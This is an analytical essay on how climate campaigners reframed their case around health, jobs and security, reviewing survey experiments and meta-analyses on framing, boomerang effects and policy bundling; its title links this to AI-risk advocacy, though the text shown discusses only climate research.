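# What climate campaigns learned from arguing about health, jobs and security, and what it means for AI risk

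## How climate campaigners came to argue from health, jobs and security

Until the mid-2000s, most climate campaigners argued for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by pointing to the science of warming and its damage to nature. From about 2007 a growing number, most visibly in the United States, argued for the same cuts on the grounds that warming makes people ill, clean energy creates jobs, and a hotter world is less secure. They hoped to win over people who do not think of themselves as environmentalists. Researchers have since tested these arguments in surveys, and legislatures and armed forces have acted on some of them, so there is now a long record of the new approach's benefits and drawbacks. People who want governments to act on risks from artificial intelligence have a similar choice of arguments but a much shorter record of their own.

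### Words, messengers and policies

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one side of it, such as its effects on health. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, describes frames as storylines that explain why something is a problem, who may be responsible for it and what to do about it. The conventional one for climate change is the climate-risk frame, in which countries should cut emissions to avoid dangerous warming. Opposing sides can use the same frame. Nisbet points out that conservatives had long talked about the economy to oppose climate policy, and that by 2009 environmentalists were doing the same to promote it. A counter-frame is an opposing message that people hear alongside the first, such as denial of the science or a warning about costs.

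Scholars have used the word "framing" inconsistently. Badullovich (2020), in *Framing climate change for effective communication*, collected 274 articles on climate framing and found that their definitions and methods varied. For anyone who wants to learn from campaigns, the most damaging confusion is between changing the words, changing the messenger and changing the policy.

Campaigners can change their argument for a climate policy without changing the policy itself. For example, they can promote the same plan for cleaner power stations and more bus lanes as a way to limit warming or as a way to reduce asthma attacks. The reduction in asthma attacks is a co-benefit, meaning a gain from climate policy other than less warming.

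Campaigns can change who makes the case. "We are not your traditional environmentalists," the retired general Gordon Sullivan told reporters in April 2007, according to Government Executive's *Panel says climate change poses security threat* (2007). A general may persuade a conservative because he knows about security. He may also persuade simply because he does not sound like a Democrat, which would make him a partisan cue. People use such cues to tell which party backs a policy, and so decide whether to back it themselves.

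Policy bundling combines climate measures and economic or social programmes in one proposal, which changes the policy itself as well as its description. For example, a bill that pays for factories and job training along with wind farms gives voters something that a limit on emissions alone does not.

Campaigns tend to combine these arguments. The Apollo Alliance, a coalition of American labour and environmental groups, went public in June 2003 with the motto "Freedom from Mid-East oil. One million new energy jobs." The environmental magazine Grist noticed that the motto didn't mention the environment, and the alliance's president, Bracken Hendricks, confirmed that the omission was deliberate. The alliance proposed a ten-year, $300 billion federal investment in clean technology and green building. Unions of steelworkers, machinists and mineworkers endorsed the campaign.

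While it worked out its strategy, the alliance polled voters in Pennsylvania. Asked for the most important issue of the day, 2 percent named the environment and 72 percent named economic distress and the loss of manufacturing jobs. Then 72 percent said they would strongly support a plan to develop a green economy and create 1 to 3 million manufacturing jobs. That plan was itself a jobs programme, so the poll doesn't show how many of them would have backed a cap on emissions described in the same terms.

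### The case for reframing

Nisbet began with the failure of the older approach, in which scientists and advocates assumed that more and better news coverage of the science would persuade the public. Coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reached a record high, but over the same decade Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on the issue, and it stayed near the bottom of people's priorities. In a December 2008 poll, 1 percent of respondents said climate change or the environment should be the top priority for the new president and Congress, while more than 40 percent said the economy.

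His explanation was that people with no interest in science news skip it or interpret it according to their party loyalties. Frightening pictures, such as polar bears on shrinking ice and cities under water, made things worse. They showed specific effects of warming, which are less certain than the general link between emissions and temperature, so critics could dismiss the whole case as alarmism.

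Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues (2010), in *Reframing climate change as a public health issue*, added that most people think of warming as an environmental problem. In an earlier American survey that they cite, no respondent spontaneously connected climate change with a threat to people. The environmental label makes the harm seem distant, in the Arctic or in the next century. It also makes it easier to argue that the economy should grow now because a richer society will pay for the damage later.

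These writers proposed that a message should raise a consideration the listener has not weighed before, because a familiar argument has already had most of its effect. It should appeal to something the listener values regardless of their views on climate, and someone the listener trusts should deliver it repeatedly. Health was their favourite example. Parents already worry about asthma, so a message about dirty air can matter to them without any prior concern for the planet. It also shifts attention from ice sheets to the neighbourhood, and gives doctors and local health officers a reason to speak.

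*Conveying the Human Implications of Climate Change* (Maibach, Nisbet and Weathers, 2011), a later handbook for health departments, turned the theory into practical advice. It advised health officers to make the issue local and emphasise immediate gains such as more exercise, less obesity and fewer road injuries, including gains unrelated to the climate.

The same reasoning implied different messages for different people. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 2008 article by Maibach, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz that lists ways to promote energy conservation: it saves money, frees the country from foreign oil, protects one's children, and serves God by protecting his creation. Each reason should appeal to some Americans more than to others.

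One of two weaknesses visible at the time was the lack of evidence. Campaigns had already adopted the health frame by 2010, when Maibach and colleagues wrote that it had a solid theoretical basis but that, to the best of their knowledge, no empirical study yet supported it.

The other weakness is that some frames offer the public a new consideration much more than others do. Most people had not heard climate change discussed in terms of health, but they had already heard about its connection to the economy. Nisbet recounts how the Republican consultant Frank Luntz had advised his party to stress the economic damage that climate policy would do, and called this the "emotional home run". A campaigner who promises green jobs therefore enters an argument that the audience has heard from the other side for years. Nisbet saw some of this danger, and warned that optimism about clean technology invites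 doubt. His example was corn ethanol, a petrol substitute that its backers promoted as good for the economy and the climate until later research linked it to higher emissions and food prices.

### Who took up each argument, and when

Climate campaigners argued from jobs first. By January 2004, seven months after its launch, the Apollo Alliance claimed the support of 17 large unions and had raised its promise to 3.3 million jobs, according to a release in AltEnergyMag's *New Study Finds Strategic Investments in Clean Energy* (2004). The United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, one of the oldest US environmental organisations, formed the Blue-Green Alliance on 7 June 2006, according to Plant Services' *USW, Sierra Club ally in support of good jobs and a clean environment* (2006).

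In 2007 the environmentalists Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger set out the theory in *Break Through*, which urged the movement to talk about prosperity and innovation instead of pollution limits. Both presidential candidates in 2008 used a version of the argument. That year the BlueGreen Alliance held the first national green jobs conference, in Pittsburgh, which drew more than 1,000 people according to Workday Magazine's *Blue Green Alliance to organize to address climate change*. It also began sending union members to talk to fellow workers about global warming, with backing from Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection. By the time Congress took up a climate bill in 2009, unions and environmental groups were lobbying together for legislation. In 2011 the BlueGreen Alliance's members included ten unions and four environmental organisations, according to *The BlueGreen Alliance* (Young,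 Strand Rangnes and colleagues, 2011).

The security argument arrived more suddenly. In September 2006 the research organisation CNA convened eleven retired generals and admirals, according to the Wilson Center. Their report, published in April 2007, called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens existing causes of instability but is not a sole cause of conflict. Much of the report's force came from who had signed it. The Center for Global Development's *Climate Change and National Security* (2007) said the officers lent the case their prestige and credibility. General Gordon Sullivan, who chaired the group, told a committee of the House of Representatives that he had joined as a sceptic and changed his mind after listening to scientists, business leaders and officials (*Testimony of General Gordon R. Sullivan, USA (Ret.)*, 2007).

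Medical and public-health bodies took up the health argument between 2007 and 2009. *The Lancet* published special issues on climate and health in 2007 and 2009. In 2008, the World Health Organization made protecting health from climate change the theme of World Health Day, National Public Health Week in the United States took the same theme, and the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine* published its own special issue. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a climate programme around the same time. Few outsiders noticed, and Maibach and colleagues, who give most of these dates, found that even the *New York Times* gave the health angle very little space. That helps to explain why it still seemed new when they began to test it.

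These messengers had different stakes in the outcome. A retired admiral or a health officer gains little from any particular climate law, but a union's members may gain or lose jobs because of it, so the union has good reason to bargain over what the law contains.

### Three tests of success

Reframing promised broader support, and it carried two risks that its advocates discussed less. That gives three tests:

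1. Did support grow among people who were not already convinced?
2. Did anyone move away?
3. Did policy shrink to what the frame could justify?

The Apollo Alliance and the Energy Future Coalition launched in the same month, and both immediately ran into the problem of policy scope. The Energy Future Coalition's backers included a Shell executive, a Goldman Sachs banker and the head of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Grist reported that neither group could get its corporate or union members to agree to mandatory caps on carbon dioxide or to fuel-efficiency standards, though everyone accepted subsidies and tax incentives. The choice of members probably mattered more than the choice of argument. An argument about jobs doesn't require a carbon cap, but the Energy Future Coalition's members refused one even though its report named global warming as a central concern and called for cutting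 carbon dioxide emissions by a third over 25 years. It is also unclear whether a bolder plan was possible, because without the unions there might have been no coalition.

Arguments from health and security can also narrow policy by steering it towards adaptation, which reduces the harm from warming, and away from mitigation, which cuts emissions. A city that fears deaths from heat can open cooling centres, and a navy that fears flooded docks can raise them, but neither measure cuts emissions. The pull towards adaptation is likely to be strongest where campaigners engage in securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures or security bodies seem the right response. Armed forces can adapt the bases they control, but they do not control power stations.

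Researchers need to measure gains and losses in support separately, because an average can hide both. In a hypothetical survey split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a carbon tax. After everyone reads a new message, support rises to 76 percent among Democrats and falls to 36 percent among Republicans. Average support rises from 55 to 56 percent, but the gap between the parties widens from 30 points to 40.

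A campaign could truthfully announce that its message raises support. If the movements were swapped, with Republicans gaining 6 points and Democrats losing 4, the average would again be 56 percent, but the gap would narrow to 20 points, and a politician in a Republican district would see a very different result. A researcher who looked only at the average might well report no change in either case, because sampling error alone can shift a percentage by about 3 points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. Splitting that sample into two groups of 500 raises the margin to more than 4 points, so a study needs many respondents to measure small movements within one party reliably.

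Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a message moves some of its audience away from the position it argues for. McCright and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart and Nisbet (2012) in which participants read about victims of climate change. Democrats became more supportive of climate policy whoever the victims were, but Republicans became less supportive when the victims were distant and unlike themselves.

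The measured effect of a message also depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 percent of people who read nothing support a policy, compared with 54 percent of those who read the climate-risk frame and 55 percent of those who read about health. The health message raises support by 5 points compared with no message, but by only 1 point compared with the climate-risk message. The 5-point difference is relevant to a campaigner deciding whether to speak at all, and the 1-point difference to one deciding whether to replace an existing climate message. Published studies make different comparisons. The control group in McCright and colleagues' experiment saw no positive frame, while an earlier study by Lockwood (2011) used a climate change message as its control.

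Even the fairer comparison can make a new frame look more effective than it is. Most people have heard the climate-risk argument many times before they enter a study, so hearing it again changes their views less. Researchers call this prior exposure pretreatment. A new argument may therefore do better partly because it is new, and may lose that advantage once campaigns have repeated it for a few years. Opponents will also reply, and McCright and colleagues argue that experiments without a counter-frame probably overstate a message's effect outside the laboratory.

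Two designs deal with some of these problems. A megastudy tests many messages against a common control group in one large experiment, so their effects can be compared directly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features, such as a climate plan's cost or the job programme attached to it, vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Conjoint experiments are therefore good for finding out how much of a bundle's appeal comes from what the policy contains.

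## Survey experiments on the health argument

Some of the first people to test the health frame had also proposed it. Between May and August 2009, Maibach and colleagues gave 70 American adults a one-page essay describing global warming as a threat to health. Participants marked anything especially clear or helpful with a green pen and anything confusing or unhelpful with a pink one. The researchers recruited most participants on the National Mall in Washington or at an outlet mall in Maryland. Earlier research had divided the American public into six groups, and the study included at least 10 people from each. The groups run from the Alarmed, who want to act on climate change, through the Concerned, the Cautious, the Disengaged and the Doubtful to the Dismissive, who deny that it is happening.

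Maibach and colleagues expected every group except the Dismissive to respond well to the essay. The Alarmed and the Concerned clearly did. Results for the Cautious and the Disengaged were mixed, and the researchers found no evidence that the Doubtful responded well. About a third of the comments from the Dismissive called the essay biased or alarmist. In this small sample, the health frame appealed most to people who already accepted that climate change is a problem.

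Readers' ratings of individual sentences were more encouraging. Seven sentences described how warming harms health, and four described how cutting emissions would improve it, for example through cleaner air and streets better suited to walking and cycling. On a scale from −10 to 10, the sentences about benefits scored about 3 points higher than those about harm after weighting to match the population, and about 6 points higher among the Dismissive. Readers responded less favourably to a sentence about eating less meat, although it also described a health benefit.

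Participants always read about the benefits after the harms, so the order may explain part of the difference. The researchers decided to test for that difference only after looking at their data. Nobody read an essay with a different frame, so the study can't show whether the health frame did better than an environmental one would have. Readers can also find a sentence clear and still oppose the policy it describes.

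A larger experiment in December 2010 did compare frames. In it, 1,127 Americans from the same six groups each read an article about the risks of climate change to the environment, to health or to national security, and clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article angered the Doubtful and the Dismissive most. But the differences in hope were only marginally significant. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review by Chan, Koh and colleagues (2026), counts the experiment as showing no effect on hope.

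### How much of the effect lasted

Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues (2018), in *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming’s Health Impacts*, wanted to measure more than emotions and see whether any change lasted. In winter 2017 they recruited 2,254 American adults from an online panel, using quotas to make the sample resemble the country. They randomly assigned 1,853 participants to read eight essays of about 150 words each, on extreme heat, poor air, extreme weather, diseases carried by insects and rodents, contaminated water, contaminated food, hunger and mental health. The other 401 read nothing. Two to three weeks later, 59 percent of the sample completed a follow-up survey.

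| Question (scale) | Essay readers, before | Essay readers, straight after | Essay readers, 2–3 weeks later | Control group, 2–3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of warming on local people's health (−5 very bad, +5 very good) | −1.96 | −2.49 | −2.32 | −2.11 |
| Certainty about that answer (1–7) | 5.18 | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.05 |
| Worry about warming (1–4) | 3.01 | 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Harm to oneself (1–4) | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.89 | 2.80 |
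| Personal importance of the issue (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Government should do more to protect people's health from warming (1–7) | not asked | not asked | 5.37 | 5.42 |

The last two columns adjust for people's backgrounds and, except in the bottom row, their starting views. They can be compared with each other but not with the first two columns.

Right after reading, people rated warming as worse for health and were slightly more worried. Moderates and people who called themselves somewhat conservative changed their health ratings most, by about 0.8 points compared with 0.3 among the very liberal. These are before-and-after changes with no control group, because the people who read nothing didn't answer the questions again that day. The essay readers had also just answered 12 questions about each of the eight essays. Kotcher and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged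 readers to think harder about the content, and that a more natural setting might produce weaker effects.

By the follow-up, the only statistically significant overall difference was that essay readers were more certain than the control group of their view about warming and health. The two groups did not differ significantly in their opinions of what the president, Congress and other levels of government should do.

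Some ideological groups still differed from the control group. Moderates who had read the essays were more worried than moderates who had not, and the somewhat conservative considered the issue more important to them personally. The very conservative considered it less important, by 0.42 points, about twice the gain among the somewhat conservative. Kotcher and colleagues report this drop in their results but leave it out when they discuss which effects lasted. All three findings are shaky because the control group had shrunk to 227 people, an average of 45 in each of the five ideological groups. Still, anyone who cites the gains among moderates and the somewhat conservative as evidence for the health frame should also cite the drop among the very conservative.

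The eight essays also partly test the theory that an unfamiliar argument persuades better than a familiar one. Readers found the essay on mental health the most novel, but also the least relevant, the least upsetting and the hardest to understand. Essays about contaminated food and water and about disease-carrying pests were fairly new to readers and worried them more. The differences were small (on a seven-point scale, negative emotion averaged 3.94 for mental health and 4.25 for contaminated water), but they suggest that novelty doesn't help much unless people can see how the harm would reach them.

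### When health messages backfire

The boomerang effect that McCright and colleagues cite came from a story about health. In *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2011), Hart and Erik Nisbet (not the Matthew Nisbet who made the case for reframing) recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural upstate New York. A third of them read nothing. The rest read a simulated news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors, with the names and photographs of eight farmers at risk. The farmers lived in upstate New York in one version and in Georgia or France in the other. Both versions used the same photographs, and neither mentioned a political party.

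On average, neither version changed support for regulating and taxing heavy emitters, but support rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans who read about the distant farmers. Republicans who read about the local farmers were about as supportive as those who read nothing.

Hart and Nisbet attribute the split to motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in ways that protect one's existing beliefs or group loyalties. Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, describe two forms of it: people discredit claims that conflict with their views, and they seek out claims that support them. Two people can therefore read the same article and end up further apart. A Republican reading about the farmers sees that the story is about climate change, an issue on which the parties disagree, and has a motive to discount it. The farmers live in France, so they seem unlike the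 reader, which gives the reader a reason to discount the story. The reader then identifies less with them and sees less need for a policy that would help them.

Hart and Nisbet tested this by asking how much readers identified with the farmers. Republicans and independents identified less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, while Democrats identified equally with both. Readers who identified more with the farmers also supported climate policy more. However, people in the control group had no farmers to identify with, so this analysis leaves them out. It can help explain why the distant story did worse than the local one among Republicans, but not why it did worse than no story at all.

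Chu and Yang also cite a rival explanation from Druckman and McGrath, that conservatives may want an accurate answer but distrust whoever is giving it. A survey would show the same result under either explanation, but a campaigner would need a different remedy for each. A doctor whom conservatives trust might overcome distrust of the source, but would probably have less success with someone defending a party identity.

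A sample of 240 is small for questions like these. With 80 people in each group, the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 15 points. If a third of each group were Republicans, the margin for comparing the 27 Republicans in one group with the 27 in another would be about 27 points. Hart and Nisbet got more precision by measuring support on a scale and using a statistical model that drew on the whole sample. But letting the stories' effect vary by party raised the share of variation in policy support that the model explained only from 29.0 to 31.2 percent. The people they call strongly partisan Republicans sit at about 4.5 on a scale where 4 means leaning Republican and 6 means strongly Republican, so the label overstates how partisan they were.

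Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference will reach statistical significance. Hart and Nisbet warned against generalising from one study. Their result is a reason to test health messages on Republicans before using them widely, but it is weak evidence of how often such messages backfire or how much they reduce support.

Chu and Yang ran a larger test of distance in 2017. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 854 who passed an attention check. Each watched one of four animated videos, all about a minute long. The video was about the effect of climate change on either babesiosis, a tick-borne disease, or the coffee industry, in either the United States or Indonesia.

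Neither the subject nor the place made a significant difference alone. The health video led to more support for climate policy than the economic one when set in the United States, but less when set in Indonesia. The gap between liberals and conservatives was also wider after the Indonesian health video than after the American one. Chu and Yang suggest that people think about distant events in more abstract terms and so rely more on general beliefs such as ideology. They also claim in the paper's abstract that the health frame polarised people more than the economic frame did, but in their follow-up tests on policy support, the only significant difference was between the distant and near health videos.

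Chu and Yang say that distant health messages may backfire, but their experiment can't establish that. Everyone watched a video and answered the policy questions only afterwards, so we can't tell whether anyone moved away from an earlier position. The sample included only 247 conservatives, or about 60 for each video. Coffee is also an awkward test of distance because Americans drink coffee grown abroad. A bad harvest in Indonesia might affect them in a way that a tick there would not.

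Health messages can also backfire by making people less willing to act. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* (Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises work in which Levine and Kline (2017) told Americans about the risks of climate change to their own health. The messages made people more concerned about climate change but less willing to sign an online petition asking politicians to end fossil fuel extraction, so a survey that measured only concern would have missed the backlash. Levine and Kline's explanation is that people thinking about their own vulnerability feel less able to put effort into politics.

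### The evidence from 54 studies

Chan and colleagues searched for studies of health messages about environmental problems up to May 2025 and found 54, of which 37 took place in the United States. The studies had about 183,000 participants, but more than half of those were in a single study. Methods varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so they counted how many studies had results in each direction.

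| Outcome | Health message compared with no message | Health message compared with an environmental message |
|---|---|---|
| Support for policy | Higher in 4, no difference in 1 | Higher in 6, no difference in 4 |
| Intention to live more sustainably | No difference in 1 | No difference in 4 |
| Intention to take part in climate advocacy | No difference in 1 | No difference in 4 |
| Actual climate advocacy | No difference in 2 | No difference in 4, lower in 2 |
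| Intention to protect one's own health | Higher in 1 | Higher in 1 |
| Actual steps to protect one's own health | Higher in 2 | Too few studies |

The 54 studies provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Of these, 44 were randomised trials, and only 8 of those met three or more of five quality criteria. None met all five. Some of the low scores reflect poor reporting. Most trials gave too little detail about how people were randomised or whether the groups were alike at the start, but online survey software usually handles randomisation automatically. A more worrying problem is that about 45 percent of the trials didn't report whether they had checked that participants paid attention to the message or took it as intended.

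The health argument does best on policy support. Six results in the count favoured it over an environmental message, four showed no difference, and none showed it doing worse. Five of the six favourable results came from comparisons between separate groups of readers, and the sixth from a multinational experiment by Dasandi and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of messages. The four results that showed no difference include one from a well-known experiment by Bernauer and McGrath.

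This count gives small and large studies equal weight and doesn't show how much support rose. Chan and colleagues also excluded unpublished work, and researchers may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. The score of 6 to 4 therefore probably makes the health argument look somewhat more effective than it is. The count also leaves out some evidence of backlash, because Chan and colleagues considered only plain-text messages, which excluded Hart and Nisbet's illustrated news story and Chu and Yang's videos.

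The results on party are mixed, and they all come from the United States. Six studies found no difference between parties in how people responded to a health message. In two others, stressing the health benefits of climate policies raised support among Republicans but not among Democrats. Several studies that asked about ideology instead of party found larger effects among conservatives, possibly because liberals' support for climate policy was already too high to rise much further. Advocates of reframing had hoped for this pattern, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence too sparse to conclude that health messages reduce polarisation.

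A person's own health made a more consistent difference. In Kotcher and colleagues' experiment, readers with a chronic condition changed their answers more than others did on most questions right after reading the essays. A second study in the review also found stronger responses among people in poorer health. In two further studies, people with asthma were more likely than others to check the air quality after reading about pollution and health. Doctors could use this, since many of their patients already have a reason to care about the message.

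Health messages produced no more climate advocacy than environmental ones in any of the six comparisons that measured what people did. Two studies found a decrease, but both come from Levine and Kline's paper, so they don't independently confirm each other. The other four found no difference. In two of these, people had the chance to take a step such as clicking a link to sign a petition. In another, they chose which statements about climate action to share on social media. The fourth was a field experiment that tested whether the messages got 335 members of the Canadian Parliament to post in favour of climate action on Twitter.

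Health messages were much better at getting people to take precautions against air pollution, such as checking the air quality or closing the windows, particularly when the message included simple advice. A health argument can therefore steer individuals, as well as governments, towards adaptation. Chan and colleagues point out that one such precaution, running an air purifier, even uses extra energy.

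### Which version works best

Most of the evidence favours messages about the health benefits of climate solutions over messages that only describe harm. The readers with green and pink pens preferred the benefits, as did participants in two later studies that used interviews or written comments. Stressing benefits also raised support among Republicans in the two studies that found a difference by party. Uppalapati and colleagues, who reviewed 93 studies of the public, agree that people may find information about benefits clearer and more useful, but note that there is little research on this and most of it comes from Western countries.

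Chan and colleagues recommend describing the threat first and then the benefits of acting on it. Overstating the threat can be counterproductive. In one experiment on biodiversity loss, people who read a more catastrophic account of the risk to health perceived less of a threat than people who read the same facts in calmer language.

Campaigners also have to decide whose health to talk about. The experiments with farmers and ticks suggest choosing harm close to home, at least for conservative Americans, while Levine and Kline's results suggest not making it too personal. Similarly, in a study of dengue fever, a message about the risk to public health increased people's intention to get a hypothetical vaccine, but a message about the risk to their own health did not. Campaigners could do both by talking about asthma in the reader's town rather than the reader's own risk of it.

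That compromise is plausible, but few researchers have directly compared personal, local, national and global versions of a health message. In the multinational experiment by Dasandi and colleagues, describing climate change as a global problem increased support for policy, while describing it as a problem for individuals reduced support, which complicates the case for local messages. Hart and Nisbet studied Americans, as did Chu and Yang, and the distant victims in both studies were mostly foreigners. Their results may reflect how some Americans feel about other countries more than a general rule about distance.

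Some campaigners go further and talk about air pollution without mentioning climate. Uppalapati and colleagues cite a study suggesting that Republicans are more likely to support clean energy when the stated reason is cleaner air. But clean energy isn't the only way to reduce air pollution. A filter on a coal-fired power station can remove soot and leave the carbon dioxide, so people persuaded by this argument may be satisfied with much less than climate campaigners want.

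It is still unclear whether any of these versions would get more people to act politically. One experiment found that stressing the health benefits of solutions increased people's intention to take part in advocacy, but when researchers measured actual advocacy, it made no difference whether a health message described gains or losses. Most studies in the review showed people a single message and recorded their response immediately. A real campaign might repeat its message for months through doctors and local health officers, which could give people time to go from agreeing to acting.

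## Survey experiments on the jobs argument

The Apollo Alliance's poll in Pennsylvania did not show whether voters like climate policy more when someone describes it as job creation, or only when it includes real job programmes. Campaigners can change the description themselves, but job programmes have to be written into the bill and funded. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the evidence for adding job programmes is considerably stronger than the evidence for talking about jobs.

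### Describing a climate policy as job creation

An early British experiment found no advantage for the jobs argument. For *Does the framing of climate policies make a difference to public support?* (2011), Lockwood surveyed voters in 157 marginal constituencies, where elections are close. According to McCright and colleagues, Lockwood compared arguments from climate change, energy security and economic opportunity for three policies: expanding renewable energy, regulating energy efficiency, and helping developing countries to cut emissions and adapt to warming. The choice of argument made no difference to support for efficiency regulation or aid to developing countries. But people who read the economic argument for renewables supported them less than people who read the climate argument.

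Further analysis suggested that readers expected most of the new jobs to go abroad, so the promise of jobs seems to have raised a doubt that the climate argument did not. The experiment suggests that replacing a climate message with one about jobs can lose support, but it can't show whether the economic argument did worse than saying nothing.

American results are more favourable. Diamond and Zhou (2021), in *Whose policy is it anyway?*, tested arguments for a clean energy policy in a conjoint experiment with 2,145 people. Each argument cited either climate change or job creation, and came from a business, environmental or labour group. Job-creation messages from business or environmental groups worked best. Messages that persuaded one party's supporters did not backfire with the other's, and often persuaded them too.

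Surprisingly, labour groups were not among the best messengers for an argument about jobs. Perhaps people discount what a union says about jobs because they expect it to promise them, while businesses do the hiring and environmental groups have no obvious stake in employment. The result is a problem for campaigns that rely on unions to reach the general public. It is less relevant to the BlueGreen Alliance's practice of sending union members to talk to fellow workers, who may trust a union more than other people do.

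A campaign message can also inform people that a policy would create jobs in their state, which gives them a new reason to support it if they believe the claim. Stokes and Warshaw (2017) studied opinion on renewable portfolio standards, state laws that require part of the electricity supply to come from renewable sources. The 2035 Initiative's brief on their work, *Messages matter when it comes to renewable energy policy*, reports that the way campaigners talk about these laws can push support above or below a majority. Jobs were among the subjects that mattered, along with electricity bills and air pollution.

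Farmers are a harder test of the jobs argument, because most American agricultural producers doubt that humans are changing the climate. Hunt and Hillis (2025), in *The appeal of climate program framing depends on climate beliefs*, asked 853 producers to choose between public climate programmes. They preferred programmes that emphasised co-benefits, and economic co-benefits appealed to them more than social or environmental ones.

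Hunt and Hillis then grouped respondents statistically by how similar their answers were. Co-benefits had no effect on the most sceptical producers, and the most concerned responded strongly to direct climate benefits instead. The economic argument therefore seems to have worked mainly on people between the two extremes. That is still useful to a campaign, even though it doesn't win over committed opponents. But a campaign that stops mentioning the climate may give up its best argument with its keenest supporters.

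These experiments don't support a general rule that talking about jobs helps. Bernauer and McGrath considered green jobs among several alternative justifications and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*.

### Adding job programmes to the policy

The best evidence for policy bundling comes from Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*. In June and July 2019 they showed 2,476 Americans pairs of climate packages and asked which in each pair they preferred. The packages varied at random in their economic programme, social programme, carbon tax, cost to households, cost to the government and political sponsors. Each respondent judged three pairs, giving 14,856 packages to analyse.

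The table shows the separate effects of some of these features.

| Feature of the package | Compared with | Change in how often people chose it (percentage points) | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No economic programme | +12 | No significant change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | No economic programme | +10 | No significant change |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | No economic programme | +6 | No significant change |
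| Affordable housing | No social programme | +11 | No significant change |
| $15 minimum wage | No social programme | +9 | No significant change |
| Free college tuition | No social programme | +8 | Lower |
| Government-run health insurance | No social programme | +7 | Lower |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month | Up $10 a month | −12 | Similar to Democrats |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month | Up $10 a month | −21 | Similar to Democrats |
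| Government spending of $500 billion a year | $100 billion a year | −9 | Similar to Democrats |

All three job programmes made packages more popular, and none clearly reduced Republican support. Free tuition and government health insurance raised support among Democrats but lowered it among Republicans, so a campaigner who wants support from both parties has reason to choose the job programmes.

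People had to choose one package from each pair, even if they disliked both. If the four economic options came up equally often, they chose packages with no economic programme about 43 percent of the time and packages with a job guarantee about 55 percent of the time. Someone who opposes all climate policy could have contributed to that 12-point difference by choosing the less objectionable package, so it doesn't mean that another 12 percent of Americans would support a climate law.

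The experiment also can't show whether the job guarantee increased anyone's support for the climate measures, because people may have just wanted the guarantee. This would matter a great deal if Congress later dropped the guarantee and kept the carbon tax, though it might not matter to a politician who needs votes for the whole package.

Raising household energy costs by $35 a month instead of $10 reduced a package's appeal by as much as a job guarantee raised it. The experiment also made job programmes look cheaper than they might be, because it varied government spending separately. People could see a job guarantee in a package with the lowest level of spending, whereas in practice a large job guarantee would cost the government more.

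In a second experiment with the same people, Bergquist and colleagues tested different climate measures. A clean electricity standard, which requires power companies to use low-carbon sources, added 10 or 11 points to support, about as much as unionised jobs added in the first experiment. A requirement to shut coal plants by 2030 raised support among Democrats by 9 points and lowered it among Republicans by about the same amount, so a climate measure can divide the parties even as part of a bundle.

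Bundling also reached people whom campaigns for a bipartisan climate bill had tended to neglect. Health insurance and free tuition raised support more among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans, and most of the social programmes appealed most to people on low incomes. Bundling therefore broadened support, though not among the conservatives whom many advocates of reframing wanted to reach.

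### What a party label does to the same promise

The best-known American bundle is the Green New Deal, a resolution that Democrats introduced in Congress in 2019. It proposed public investment in renewable energy, efficient buildings and public transport, and also well-paid jobs and stronger bargaining rights for workers. Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found that in December 2018, when few people knew much about the idea, 81 percent of registered voters supported it, including 57 percent of conservative Republicans. By April 2019, 59 percent of voters had heard of it and Republican support had fallen sharply.

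Republicans might have turned against the policies because they learned more about them, or they might have been reacting to the name. *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (McConnell 2022) tested the effect of the name alone. Between February and April 2021, 1,203 residents of rural counties in 11 western states rated a policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive). Everyone read that it would "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure." Only some were also told that the policy was the Green New Deal.

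The name lowered support by an average of 0.64 on the seven-point scale, which McConnell converts to 9.1 percentage points. This figure measures the shift in the average answer, not the share of people who changed sides. Support fell most among Republicans, by 0.93. It fell by 0.56 among people who leaned towards neither party or didn't state one, and by 0.29 among Democrats, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A third version of the text added warnings about local drought, wildfires and heat waves, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of support.

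Even without the name, Republicans rated the policy 3.2 on average, below the neutral point of 4, so the promise of millions of jobs had not won them over. The promise may still have helped, but we can't tell because McConnell didn't test a version without the jobs. Only 0.9 percent of the people in the original sample responded, so it is uncertain how well the result describes the rural West as a whole. The low response rate doesn't undermine the comparison between the versions, because McConnell assigned them at random.

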